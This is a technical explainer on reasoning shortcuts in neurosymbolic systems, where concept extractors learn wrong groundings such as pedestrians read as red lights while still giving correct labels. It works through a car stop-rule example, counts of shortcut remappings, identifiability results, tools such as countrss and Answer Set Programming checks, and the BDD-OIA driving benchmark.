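# Trustworthy concept grounding in neurosymbolic systems for high-stakes use

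## Neurosymbolic systems and the meaning of their concepts

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit rules written by people. The network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into named properties, and the rules turn those properties into a decision. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if symbols with a defined meaning are used directly in learning or inference. This excludes chatbots that only look things up in a database.

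Neurosymbolic systems are attractive for dangerous work because they combine learned perception with written rules. Engineers can train a neural network to recognize pedestrians, which nobody can define by hand in terms of pixels. They can write the traffic code as explicit rules, which would be hard to find inside a trained network. The rules then depend on the network's concepts, so a rule about pedestrians protects them only if the network's concept of "pedestrian" matches actual pedestrians.

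### A car with one rule

A neurosymbolic system might control a car using a written rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, uses a version of this example throughout, simplified from the BDD-OIA dataset of dashcam images. "Pedestrian" and "red light" are the system's concepts, which are named, human-readable properties of the input. A neural network called the concept extractor predicts them. An inference layer then applies the rule, called the prior knowledge, to the predicted concepts and produces the label, here "stop" or "go".

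The extractor does not return a flat yes or no. It returns a probability for each concept, so the inference layer has to reason under uncertainty. The probabilistic way to do this is to go through every combination of concept values, keep the ones from which the label follows, and add up their probabilities. Write x for the image, c for a concept vector (one value for each concept), y for the label and K for the prior knowledge. Then:

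p(y | x; K) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and y together satisfy K

The stop rule fixes a single label for each combination of concepts, so the plain sum gives probabilities that add up to one. If the rules allowed several labels for the same combination, the sum would need rescaling. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent.

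| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |

"Stop" collects 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92, and "go" gets the remaining 0.08.

Training uses the same sum to work back from the label to the concepts. Developers usually supply only images and correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network to make the correct label more probable. The data do not indicate which of the three "stop" rows was the true one. In the example, the probability of "stop" rises at a rate of 0.8 as the red-light probability increases, but at a rate of only 0.1 as the pedestrian probability increases. The update therefore mostly strengthens the concept that was already more probable, regardless of what the picture shows.

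### Four ways of using the rules

Research on wrongly grounded concepts has concentrated on four architectures, which differ in where the rules enter.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) applies the sum above directly, in both training and use. It extends an existing language for probabilistic logic programs by letting neural networks supply some of the probabilities. Any label that contradicts the rules gets probability zero. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact form to keep the computation manageable. One of its examples has the same logical structure as the car example. A player wins if a drawn ball is red or if either of two coins shows heads, and the network has to learn to recognise heads from wins and losses alone. When the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads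 and the second 0.2, the learning signal for the first is eight times as strong (0.4 against 0.05), the same ratio as between red light and pedestrian above.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns the sum into a penalty called the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. The method multiplies this penalty by a weight and adds it to the ordinary training loss. For the car, the penalty would be −ln 0.92, or about 0.08, on an image labelled "stop" and −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, on an image labelled "go". After training, the network produces the label without the rule, which saves memory and time.

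*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses fuzzy logic. It replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic, and trains the network to make the rules as true as possible. In the common product version, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which for the car happens to give 0.92 again. This agreement is not reliable, because "pedestrian or pedestrian" comes out at 0.36, although it means the same as "pedestrian", which has 0.2. Marconato and colleagues list this sensitivity to how a rule is written among the drawbacks of fuzzy logic.

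Abductive Learning works backwards from an example's label to the concepts that could explain it. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) set out an early form in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*. Suppose the network detects nothing in an image labelled "stop". The rule excludes that, so a logic module lists the combinations that would explain the label (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), picks the one closest to the network's prediction, and returns it as a training target. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) calls these steps abduction and selection, and points out that the list is often long although only one entry is right. If the image shows a pedestrian but the network leaned slightly towards "red light", it will learn "red light". Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, show that this loop can entrench a wrong reading.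 They also found that two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, settled on different readings of the same supervision, so a concept's meaning can depend on a technical setting chosen for other reasons.

DeepProbLog and Abductive Learning guarantee labels that agree with the rules. The Semantic Loss does so only if the penalty reaches exactly zero in training, and even then the labels may break the rules on new images. Marconato and colleagues are inconsistent about Logic Tensor Networks, including them in one passage among the methods whose output always complies but warning in another that it may not. The warning seems the safer reading, because a Logic Tensor Network first fixes the most probable concepts and then looks for the label that fits the rules best. Under the stop rule, every combination of concepts has a label that satisfies the rule. But if we add a rule that a traffic light cannot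 be red and green at once, no label can satisfy the rules when the network predicts both colours.

### What the rules are meant to buy

Marconato and colleagues credit these systems with four benefits: accuracy, validity (the output complies with the rules), reusable concepts, and interpretability.

There is decent evidence that logical rules improve accuracy, though the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues raised a plain network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38% by adding unlabelled images and the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. A method that rewarded confident predictions, without using any logic, reached 96.27%, so the rule added about two points beyond that.

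Validity guarantees only that the label is consistent with the concepts the system predicted. The car will never choose "go" while its concept layer contains a pedestrian, but it could still do so if it fails to detect a pedestrian in the street.

Reuse means pairing a trained extractor with new rules. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote that their digit recogniser, trained with only sums of digits as feedback, could serve "arbitrary tasks involving digits". Interpretability means that a self-driving car can report the concept that made it stop, such as a red light.

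Both of these benefits depend on grounding, the link between a concept inside the system and the thing in the world that it names. If an extractor's "pedestrian" concept detects something else, the error will carry into every new set of rules, and an explanation that cites a red light is false if there was none. A system can still produce accurate and valid labels when its concepts are badly grounded. Marconato and colleagues conclude that wrong concepts are not an issue where such labels are the only goal. That is right if the rules and the roads stay as they were in training, but this is a strong assumption for a car.

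### Names and things

The word "grounding" has other uses in the field. Badreddine and colleagues use it to mean assigning numbers and functions to symbols. Every trained network has a grounding in that sense, even one that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. Developers of language models often use the word to mean retrieving and citing documents. The sense that matters for safety comes from Harnad's 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*.

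Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that people read into them. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each meaningless string of characters leads only to more of them. The car's rule has the same problem. Replacing "pedestrian" with "C2" throughout would not change what the inference layer computes. The English word helps engineers read the rule, but it may also mislead them. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol means whatever its author decided, so people tend to assume the same of a symbol that a network has learned.

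Harnad distinguished discrimination, which is judging whether and how much two inputs differ, from identification, which is giving an input its proper name. A person could tell horses apart, and even say which of them look most alike, without knowing that they were horses. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to identify things from sensory images paired with feedback that supplies their names. A car that learns only from "stop" and "go" never gets this feedback. It has to sort scenes well enough to brake at the right moments, but nothing in its training requires it to attach the right names to what it has sorted.

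In Harnad's scheme, compound symbols inherit their grounding from the symbols they are built from. Someone who can identify horses and stripes could recognise a zebra on first sight from the description "horse with stripes". Any error in the grounding of "horse" therefore carries over to "zebra", just as an error in "pedestrian" carries over to every rule that uses it.

Dai and colleagues motivate Abductive Learning with the story of Charles Bowditch, who deciphered Mayan numerals by trying out readings of the carved signs until the calendar arithmetic came out right. They wanted a machine to do the same. But Harnad had already noted that decipherers succeed because their efforts are "grounded in a first language and in real world experience". Bowditch knew what numbers and days were, while a concept extractor that starts from random weights has only the arithmetic to guide it.

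### Pedestrians taken for red lights

Imagine an extractor whose "red light" output fires for red lights and pedestrians alike, and whose "pedestrian" output never fires at all.

| On the road | Concepts if well grounded | Concepts this extractor predicts | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | go |
| red light | red light | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
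| both | pedestrian, red light | red light | stop |

Every label is correct and follows from the rule, and the training loss is as low as it can go, but the system has grounded its concepts wrongly. This is a reasoning shortcut. More images of the same kind will not help, because the table already contains every situation that the two concepts can describe. Researchers can count the wrong groundings that a given rule admits, and experiments on driving data show that trained networks do learn them.

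The harm appears when such an extractor is reused under different rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) places it in an autonomous ambulance with one added rule: in an emergency, the ambulance may ignore red lights. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the extractor predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule permits crossing and the ambulance drives on. The inference has no flaw, and its output is valid in the technical sense. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes shortcuts as "invisible at the label level" and as undermining the safety argument that motivates neurosymbolic systems, which seems to fit the ambulance example.

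### Other ways for a concept to go wrong

A concept can also fail to match its name because the system makes ordinary recognition errors, because it relies on a spurious cue, or because its vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs. These three causes need different remedies.

If the extractor misses a pedestrian in fog, the car may output "go" on an image labelled "stop", which increases the training loss. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues distinguished such errors from shortcuts. Better learning or more examples can in principle remove concept errors that reduce accuracy, whereas a shortcut can remain even after training has fully succeeded. Gao and Jiang prove that training can also get stuck on wrong concepts when only the correct interpretation satisfies every constraint. These stuck systems violate some of the constraints, so checking them against the rules and training labels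 would expose them.

A spurious cue is a feature that happens to accompany a concept in the training data. If most pedestrians in the images stand on marked crossings, the extractor may learn to detect the painted stripes instead of the people. This error comes from the data, and adding pictures of empty crossings and of people elsewhere on the road would correct it. A shortcut can survive even in a dataset that contains every combination, because the rule itself gives the intended and unintended groundings the same labels. One network can have both problems.

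When the vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs, correct concepts can be incompatible with correct labels. Suppose a training image shows an empty road and a stop sign, with the label "stop". A well-grounded extractor finds no pedestrian and no red light, so the car wrongly goes. The extractor can fit the label only if "pedestrian" or "red light" fires for stop signs. More training can't fix this; someone has to add "stop sign" to the vocabulary. Even then, Marconato and colleagues warn, an extractor whose "red light" is already corrupted may, on further training, learn to equate it with the new concept.

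Theoretical work has mostly set this case aside. Marconato and colleagues assume that the true concepts always suffice to determine the label, but concede that this may not hold in practice. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that concept bottleneck models, neural networks that predict named concepts and then compute the label from them, are similarly restricted because they assume a fixed vocabulary of concepts. These models are also prone to leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts mean.

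### Why the concepts go unmarked

The obvious remedy for a shortcut is concept supervision, in which people mark whether each training image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. This is the feedback that Harnad's proposal required. Developers mostly skip it because of the cost. A log of when a human driver braked can supply "stop" and "go" labels almost for free, but someone has to look at every frame to mark the concepts, and look again whenever developers add a new concept to the rules. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this expense as the obstacle to scaling full supervision.

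Prior knowledge does not always constrain the learned concepts to behave as expected, as the very small example of four scenes in the table above shows. In 2023, however, Marconato and colleagues described a general consensus that it does, a belief that also made the labour seem unnecessary.

Marking only some of the images is a natural compromise, but the choice of images matters. If people mark only the scenes that contain a pedestrian and no red light, the extractor in the table no longer fits the training data. However, an extractor that recognises every pedestrian but also predicts one at every red light still fits.

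## Digit arithmetic and when correct answers guarantee correct concepts

Before training a system, researchers can count how many wrong groundings a set of rules allows. They usually study this on small arithmetic tasks, where nobody disputes what the concepts should be. Most of these tasks use images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the system has to learn to recognize the digits from the arithmetic answers alone.

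### Counting the groundings that fit

Let g be the combination of true concepts in an input, and c the combination that the extractor predicts. A concept remapping is a function α from true concepts to learned ones, so c = α(g). For a well-grounded extractor, α(g) = g for every g. For the extractor that mistook pedestrians for red lights, α maps both "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" to "red light", and leaves the other two combinations unchanged.

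Let β(g) be the label that the rules assign to g. Training on labels cannot tell a remapping apart from the intended one if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of such remappings is the number of groundings that fit the labels perfectly. This gives:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, summed over every α the network could learn

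The bracket is worth 1 for a remapping that meets the condition and 0 for one that does not. The final −1 takes away the intended remapping, so any result above zero means that a shortcut exists. (The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues has "greater than 1" at this point, which seems to be a slip, because the formula there has already subtracted the intended remapping.)

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A network could read each of the four possible inputs as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. The inputs 00 and 11 share the label 0, and a remapping keeps their labels right if it sends each of them to 00 or 11, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The inputs 01 and 10 share the label 1, and there are also 4 ways to keep their labels right. So 4 × 4 = 16 remappings preserve every label. One of them reads every input correctly, and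 the other 15 are shortcuts.

The count falls sharply if the network reads each bit separately with the same extractor. Only four remappings are possible: leave every bit alone, flip every bit, read everything as 0, or read everything as 1. The last two fail because the answer would always be 0. Flipping every bit is the only shortcut left, and it gets every answer right because two bits that differ still differ after both are flipped. Using a different extractor for each bit doesn't change the count, because both extractors would have to flip their bits to keep the answers right.

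The car's rule works the same way. Only one situation, an empty road, has the label "go", so the extractor must read it correctly. Three situations have the label "stop" (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), and the extractor can read each of them as any of the three. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, if M combinations of concepts produce the same label, they multiply the count by M to the power of M. If we add stop signs as a third reason to stop, seven combinations lead to "stop", and the number of remappings that fit rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543.

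### What changes the count

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the design of the network, all of which appear in the formula. The table applies the formula to variations of the car's task. Where it shows a product, the factors are the numbers of permitted readings of an empty road, a pedestrian, a red light, and a pedestrian with a red light.

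| Change to the car's task | Remappings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 26 |
| a different label for each of the four situations | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| a second label for whether both are present | 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 3 |
| no training images that show both | 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 35 |
| people mark the scenes with a pedestrian and no red light | 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | 8 |
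| the network must be able to redraw the scene from its concepts | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 5 |
| each learned concept can depend on only one true concept | 2 | 1 |

Whether correct answers guarantee correct concepts depends mostly on the rules. If every situation had its own label, the labels would identify the concepts and no shortcut could fit. Traffic rules don't work this way, because they are meant to reduce many situations to a few actions. Adding a second task that uses the same concepts is more realistic, and even a single label for whether both concepts are present cuts the number of shortcuts from 26 to 3.

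Gaps in the data make the problem worse and more dangerous. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the labels don't constrain how the extractor reads that situation. Nine of the 36 remappings read it as an empty road, so the car would drive on. One of the nine reads every training scene correctly and fails only on the missing combination.

An example from the 2026 overview shows how two more training examples can remove every shortcut. A system learns to add from two examples, a 2 and a 3 with the answer 5, and a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9. Six pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten pairs add up to 9, so there are 60 ways to read the four digits that give the right answers. Only one is correct, and the other 59 are shortcuts, such as reading the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6. The two new examples are two fives with the answer 10, and a 3 and a 5 with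 the answer 8. The first means that the 5 must be read correctly. The 4 then follows from the sum of 9, the 3 from the sum of 8, and the 2 from the sum of 5.

The training objective can also reward the network for reconstructing its input from the concepts it predicted. The network must then predict different concepts for different situations, provided that it has nowhere else to store the difference. The three "stop" situations can only be exchanged with one another, which leaves six remappings. This rules out an extractor that treats pedestrians and red lights as the same concept, but not one that swaps them. The objective can also include concept supervision. Labeling only the situation with pedestrians and no red light leaves eight shortcuts.

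The last row of the table restricts the network. If each learned concept can depend on only one true concept, the only shortcut left is the straight swap, and labeling a single kind of scene, a pedestrian without a red light, would remove it. This restriction is easy to build when the input is two separate digit images. But a dashcam image shows pedestrians and traffic lights together, and an ordinary network doesn't keep them apart. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, suggest cutting the image into objects and processing each one separately. The concepts then depend on a separate object detector, which has to find the pedestrian before the extractor can identify them.

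### From zero shortcuts to correct concepts

The formula counts only deterministic remappings, which assign each situation a single reading, but extractors output probabilities. On every "stop" scene, the car's extractor could put half its probability on "pedestrian" and half on "red light", and "stop" would still get a probability of 1. If two deterministic remappings fit, there are infinitely many blends of them. (Some methods use these blends to make a system uncertain about its ambiguous concepts.) So a count of zero is useful only if it rules out the blends too.

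Bortolotti and colleagues proved a theorem for the harder case in which the system also learns its inference layer. When the rules are fixed, the theorem implies that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every system that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. This property is called identifiability. The theorem assumes that the input always reveals the true concepts, that these concepts determine the label, and that the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

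Extremality means that hedging between concepts with different labels never pays. Take two combinations of concepts, c and c′, whose most probable labels differ, and a mixture that puts probability λ on c and 1 − λ on c′. Extremality requires that, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1:

max p(y | mixture) < max( max p(y | c), max p(y | c′) ), where each inner maximum is over the labels y

For the car, "nothing there" gives "go" a probability of 1, and "red light" gives "stop" a probability of 1. A 0.7 to 0.3 mixture of the two gives "go" a probability of only 0.7, so the condition holds. Mixing readings with different labels therefore lowers the likelihood, and training discourages it. A system can still mix readings that share a label. In a probabilistic system, however, each of these mixtures combines deterministic remappings that fit, so none is possible when the intended remapping is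 the only one that fits.

The theorem needs the strict inequality. The 2025 preprint has "less than or equal to", while the 2026 overview has "less than". An inference layer that rounds, applying the rules only to the most probable combination of concepts, would give "go" a probability of 1 for the 0.7 to 0.3 mixture, which satisfies the weaker condition. An extractor that assigned only 70% probability to the true concepts could then fit the data perfectly, and the theorem would fail. According to the overview, DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy the strict version.

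Bortolotti and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on two tasks, the first without shortcuts and the second with them. Each task had 42,000 training examples made of pairs of MNIST digits, covering every pair of digits, and the network read each digit separately. In the first task (MNIST-Add), the label was the sum of the digits. In the second (MNIST-SumParity), it was only the sum's parity, meaning whether it was odd or even. By the formula, a remapping fits the second task if it keeps the parity of every digit or flips the parity of every digit. That gives 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 remappings, and all but one are shortcuts.

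| Task | F1 score for labels | F1 score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| whether the sum is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 |

The F1 score combines missed and false identifications into one number, where 1 is perfect. The labels look equally good in both tasks, but the concepts are nearly perfect in one and mostly wrong in the other. On the parity task, DeepProbLog also left about 36% of the ten digit names unused, averaged over five runs. A network can solve this task with just two names, for example by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

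### How far label errors limit concept errors

The identifiability theorem applies to a perfect fit. Real systems make mistakes, so engineers also want to know whether a low error rate on labels implies a low error rate on concepts. The next two results, both from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, show that the answer depends on the rules.

The first, from *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses a measure called knowledge complexity, which is the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. In the car example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the images are split evenly between the two labels, the knowledge complexity is 2. The maximum is 3, reached when every label leaves exactly one explanation. Yang and colleagues proved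 that whenever the value is below the maximum, and the network is flexible enough, some extractor has zero label risk and unlimited concept risk.

Risk here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the system assigns to the right answer. Suppose an extractor gives the true reading of a pedestrian scene a probability of 0.01 and gives the rest to "red light". The system still predicts "stop" with certainty, so the label risk is zero, but the concept risk on that scene is 4.6. At a probability of 0.0001 it is 9.2, and it keeps growing as the probability shrinks. The infinity in the theorem is partly a product of the logarithm, since an extractor's error rate can't exceed 100%. The theorem shows that such an extractor exists, so a perfect score on labels puts no upper limit on concept risk under a rule like the car's. It doesn't show that training will find such an extractor.

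Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* for inputs made of k pieces, such as k digit images, all read by the same network. Their result requires the rules to give different labels to any two inputs that each repeat a different value k times. Addition meets this condition because two zeros make 0, two ones make 2, and so on, but XOR does not because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

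Pairs of identical digits rule out shortcuts in addition when the network reads each digit separately. If it reads the digit 5 as some value v, it reads two fives as v and v. The label for that pair is 10, so v must be 5, and the same argument works for every other digit. If the network instead took in both images at once, it could read each of the ten pairs that sum to 9 as any of those ten pairs and still get the sum right. That sum alone would multiply the number of mappings consistent with the labels by 10¹⁰.

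When the condition holds, Wang and colleagues bound the concept error by a constant times the k-th root of the label error. The root arises because a misreading may be certain to change the label only when the network makes it on all k pieces at once, which is rarer than making it on one. Leaving the constant aside, a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of 10% for two digits and about 32% for four. The training data needed to reach a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so longer sums require much more data. When the condition fails, a system can have no label errors and still get every concept wrong, as happens in XOR when the network flips every bit.

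This result clearly separates addition from XOR, but it is of little use for the car. It requires an input that divides into pieces, and Marconato and colleagues describe extending it to other kinds of network as an open problem.

### Counting shortcuts with countrss

Remappings quickly become too numerous to check by hand. Two yes-or-no concepts have 256, and three have 8⁸, or almost 17 million. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released a counting tool, countrss, as part of the rsbench collection of benchmark tasks. It represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones that records which true concept leads to which predicted concept. It then encodes the requirement that every training label stay correct as a logical formula, whose solutions are exactly the remappings that meet the requirement. To count these solutions, countrss uses an existing program, ApproxMC, which estimates the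 number to within a chosen margin with a chosen probability.

Engineers need only the rules and the combinations of concepts in the data to run the check, so they can compare several designs before choosing one. For the car, the check would find the extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights. It would reject an extractor that never predicts a pedestrian but is otherwise correct, because that extractor gives the wrong label when a pedestrian appears without a red light.

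However, countrss assumes that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. An extractor whose "red light" concept fires for pedestrians as well as red lights breaks this assumption, so countrss does not count such extractors. In the table above, the assumption reduces the count from 26 shortcuts to one. A low count from countrss may therefore greatly understate the number of shortcuts available to an ordinary network that takes a whole image as input.

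The encoding also needs checking. Bortolotti and colleagues used an extended version of countrss on the parity task with growing sets of digits, and reported 11 and 63 shortcuts for the two smallest sets. Working the formula by hand gives 5 shortcuts for the digits 0 to 2 and 31 for the digits 0 to 3. The published figures would match the formula if the tool had counted every remapping twice. Double counting would not change how steeply the number of shortcuts grows, which they report reaching about 262,000 for the largest set, but it seems wise to try the tool on a case small enough to count by hand.

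### Searching for a second solution

It is often enough to know whether any shortcut exists. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check this with Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver lists every assignment that satisfies a set of rules. Here, each assignment maps the network's outputs to the concepts they mean. Engineers specify the constraints and the intended meanings. The method confirms that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, then excludes that solution and searches for another. Any further solution is a shortcut, and if there are none, the task is free of shortcuts.

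One of their examples has four outputs, n0 to n3, which should mean the digits 0 to 3. The only constraints are that n0 and n3 add up to 3, and that n1 and n2 add up to 3. Takemura and colleagues normally require a bijective mapping, in which each output has its own digit and no digit is left over. There are four choices for n0, and each one determines n3. The two remaining digits also add up to 3, and they can go to n1 and n2 in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings:

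| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | Still valid if n1 must mean 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes (intended) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Fixing n1 as 1 leaves two mappings. The number given in the paper's introduction is four, in both the KR conference version by Takemura and colleagues and the extended version, but the derivation of the same step in an appendix to the extended version gives two. Four would be correct if several outputs could share a digit, because there would then be 16 mappings to start with. Fixing n0 as 0 as well leaves only the intended mapping.

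The repair method automates these steps. It finds a shortcut, picks an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, fixes that output to its intended meaning, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. Each fix adds one line of logic, but a network will satisfy it only if someone provides labelled examples of that concept. Takemura and colleagues therefore also ask how many concepts a person would have to identify. With r possible concepts and k shortcuts, the minimum is the logarithm of k + 1 to base r, rounded up. In the example, log₄ 8 rounds up to 2, and identifying two concepts is enough.

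Takemura and colleagues show that checking whether any two concepts can be swapped is not enough to replace the full search. In their counterexample, three outputs must follow a cycle in which 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0. Swapping any two digits breaks the cycle, but shifting all three by one preserves it. Similarly, a system given only the order in which a traffic light changes from green to amber to red could get all three colours wrong without swapping any two of them.

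Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the full search is hard in the worst case. A single alternative mapping proves that a shortcut exists and can be verified quickly, but proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of candidates. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest repair from a given list of possible fixes is NP-hard.

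Takemura and colleagues ran the check on eight rsbench tasks. None took more than about half a second, though they stopped the search at 10,000 mappings. The last column of the table shows how many outputs the repair method had to fix when concepts could be shared.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs can share a concept | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Outputs fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
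| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

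The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. The method had to fix all 21 outputs for BDD-OIA and all eight for Kandinsky, in effect telling the system what every concept means, so the rules contributed almost nothing to the grounding there. Choosing the fixes at random solved CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven of the eight outputs fixed. Neither the method nor random choice solved SDD-OIA within 100 rounds.

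The driving figures are less certain than the digit figures because Takemura and colleagues used only eight handmade examples for each driving task instead of the full dataset. More examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero would still be zero on the full data, but a high count might fall. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may be overestimates.

### What a zero count certifies

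MNIST-Half shows how much a certificate can depend on which mappings are checked. The task uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If each digit must have its own name, only the intended reading works, and the check finds no shortcuts. But a network could give two digits the same name, reading both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2. The last two sums would then become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, which are still correct.

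Requiring a different name for each concept can hide valid mappings in which concepts share a name. In Takemura and colleagues' own results for MNIST-Half, the intended mapping is the only valid one among bijective mappings, but not among all mappings. They argue that the requirement loses nothing, because mappings with shared names are already excluded if the intended mapping is the only valid one, but this holds only if it is unique among all mappings. Shared names also occur in practice, as when DeepProbLog merged digits on the parity task. Anyone certifying a real system should use the version of the check that allows shared names, which Takemura and colleagues also provide, unless the network's design keeps the concepts distinct.

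A certificate also assumes that the rules are correct and complete. If the vocabulary lacks a concept that the labels depend on, the count of remappings describes a different task from the one the system is learning. The theory further assumes that the input reveals every concept. Counting remappings does not help when this assumption fails, as when a parked van hides a child from the camera.

Even when all of these assumptions hold, the certificate applies to the task, not to a particular trained network. The identifiability theorem applies to a system that fits the labels as well as possible, with unlimited data. Training may not achieve that fit, or may get stuck on wrong concepts, as Gao and Jiang showed for Abductive Learning. The theorem also guarantees correct concepts only for the kinds of input that occur in training. A network trained on daytime images could meet all the theorem's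 conditions and still fail to recognise pedestrians at night.

A zero count is still useful because it makes ordinary testing more informative. In digit addition, a network that consistently misreads a digit will eventually give a wrong sum, so testers who have only the correct sums can discover that the concepts are wrong. Under the car's stop rule, 26 wrong groundings would pass every test that checks only the answer, so testers can find them only by comparing the predicted concepts with what is actually on the road.

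## Driving benchmarks where correct decisions hide wrong concepts

To test a model's concepts on real driving scenes, researchers need images labelled with both the right decision and the reasons for it. BDD-OIA, the dataset behind the car example, has both. Its frames come from a large collection of driving videos and show complicated scenes in which several actions are possible. Annotators labelled each frame for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) lists 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. The paper's rsbench suite also contains SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart in which researchers can change the scenes and the rules.

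### The traffic rules in BDD-OIA

Three of the concepts are reasons to move forward: a green light, traffic ahead that the car can follow, and a clear road. Six are reasons to stop: a red light, a traffic sign, and four kinds of obstacle (a car, a person, a rider or something else). Left and right turns have six concepts each. A left turn requires a left lane, a green light for turning left, or traffic to follow to the left. A missing lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left rules it out. Other rules relate the concepts to each other. For example, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle, and a car that must stop may not move forward.

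Even a rule book this small is easy to get wrong. In the short version that Bortolotti and colleagues print, a green light implies "forward" and an obstacle implies "stop", so the rules contradict each other when a pedestrian crosses at a green light. The full version must give priority to stopping, because in 2023 Marconato and colleagues counted 280 combinations of concepts that lead to "stop", and only 63 of them include no reason to move forward.

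The rules do little to determine the concepts. Besides the 280 combinations for "stop", there are 7 for "forward", and each turn has 7 combinations that permit it and 57 that don't. Counting the same way as for the simplified car gives about 10⁹⁰³ groundings that would get every action right.

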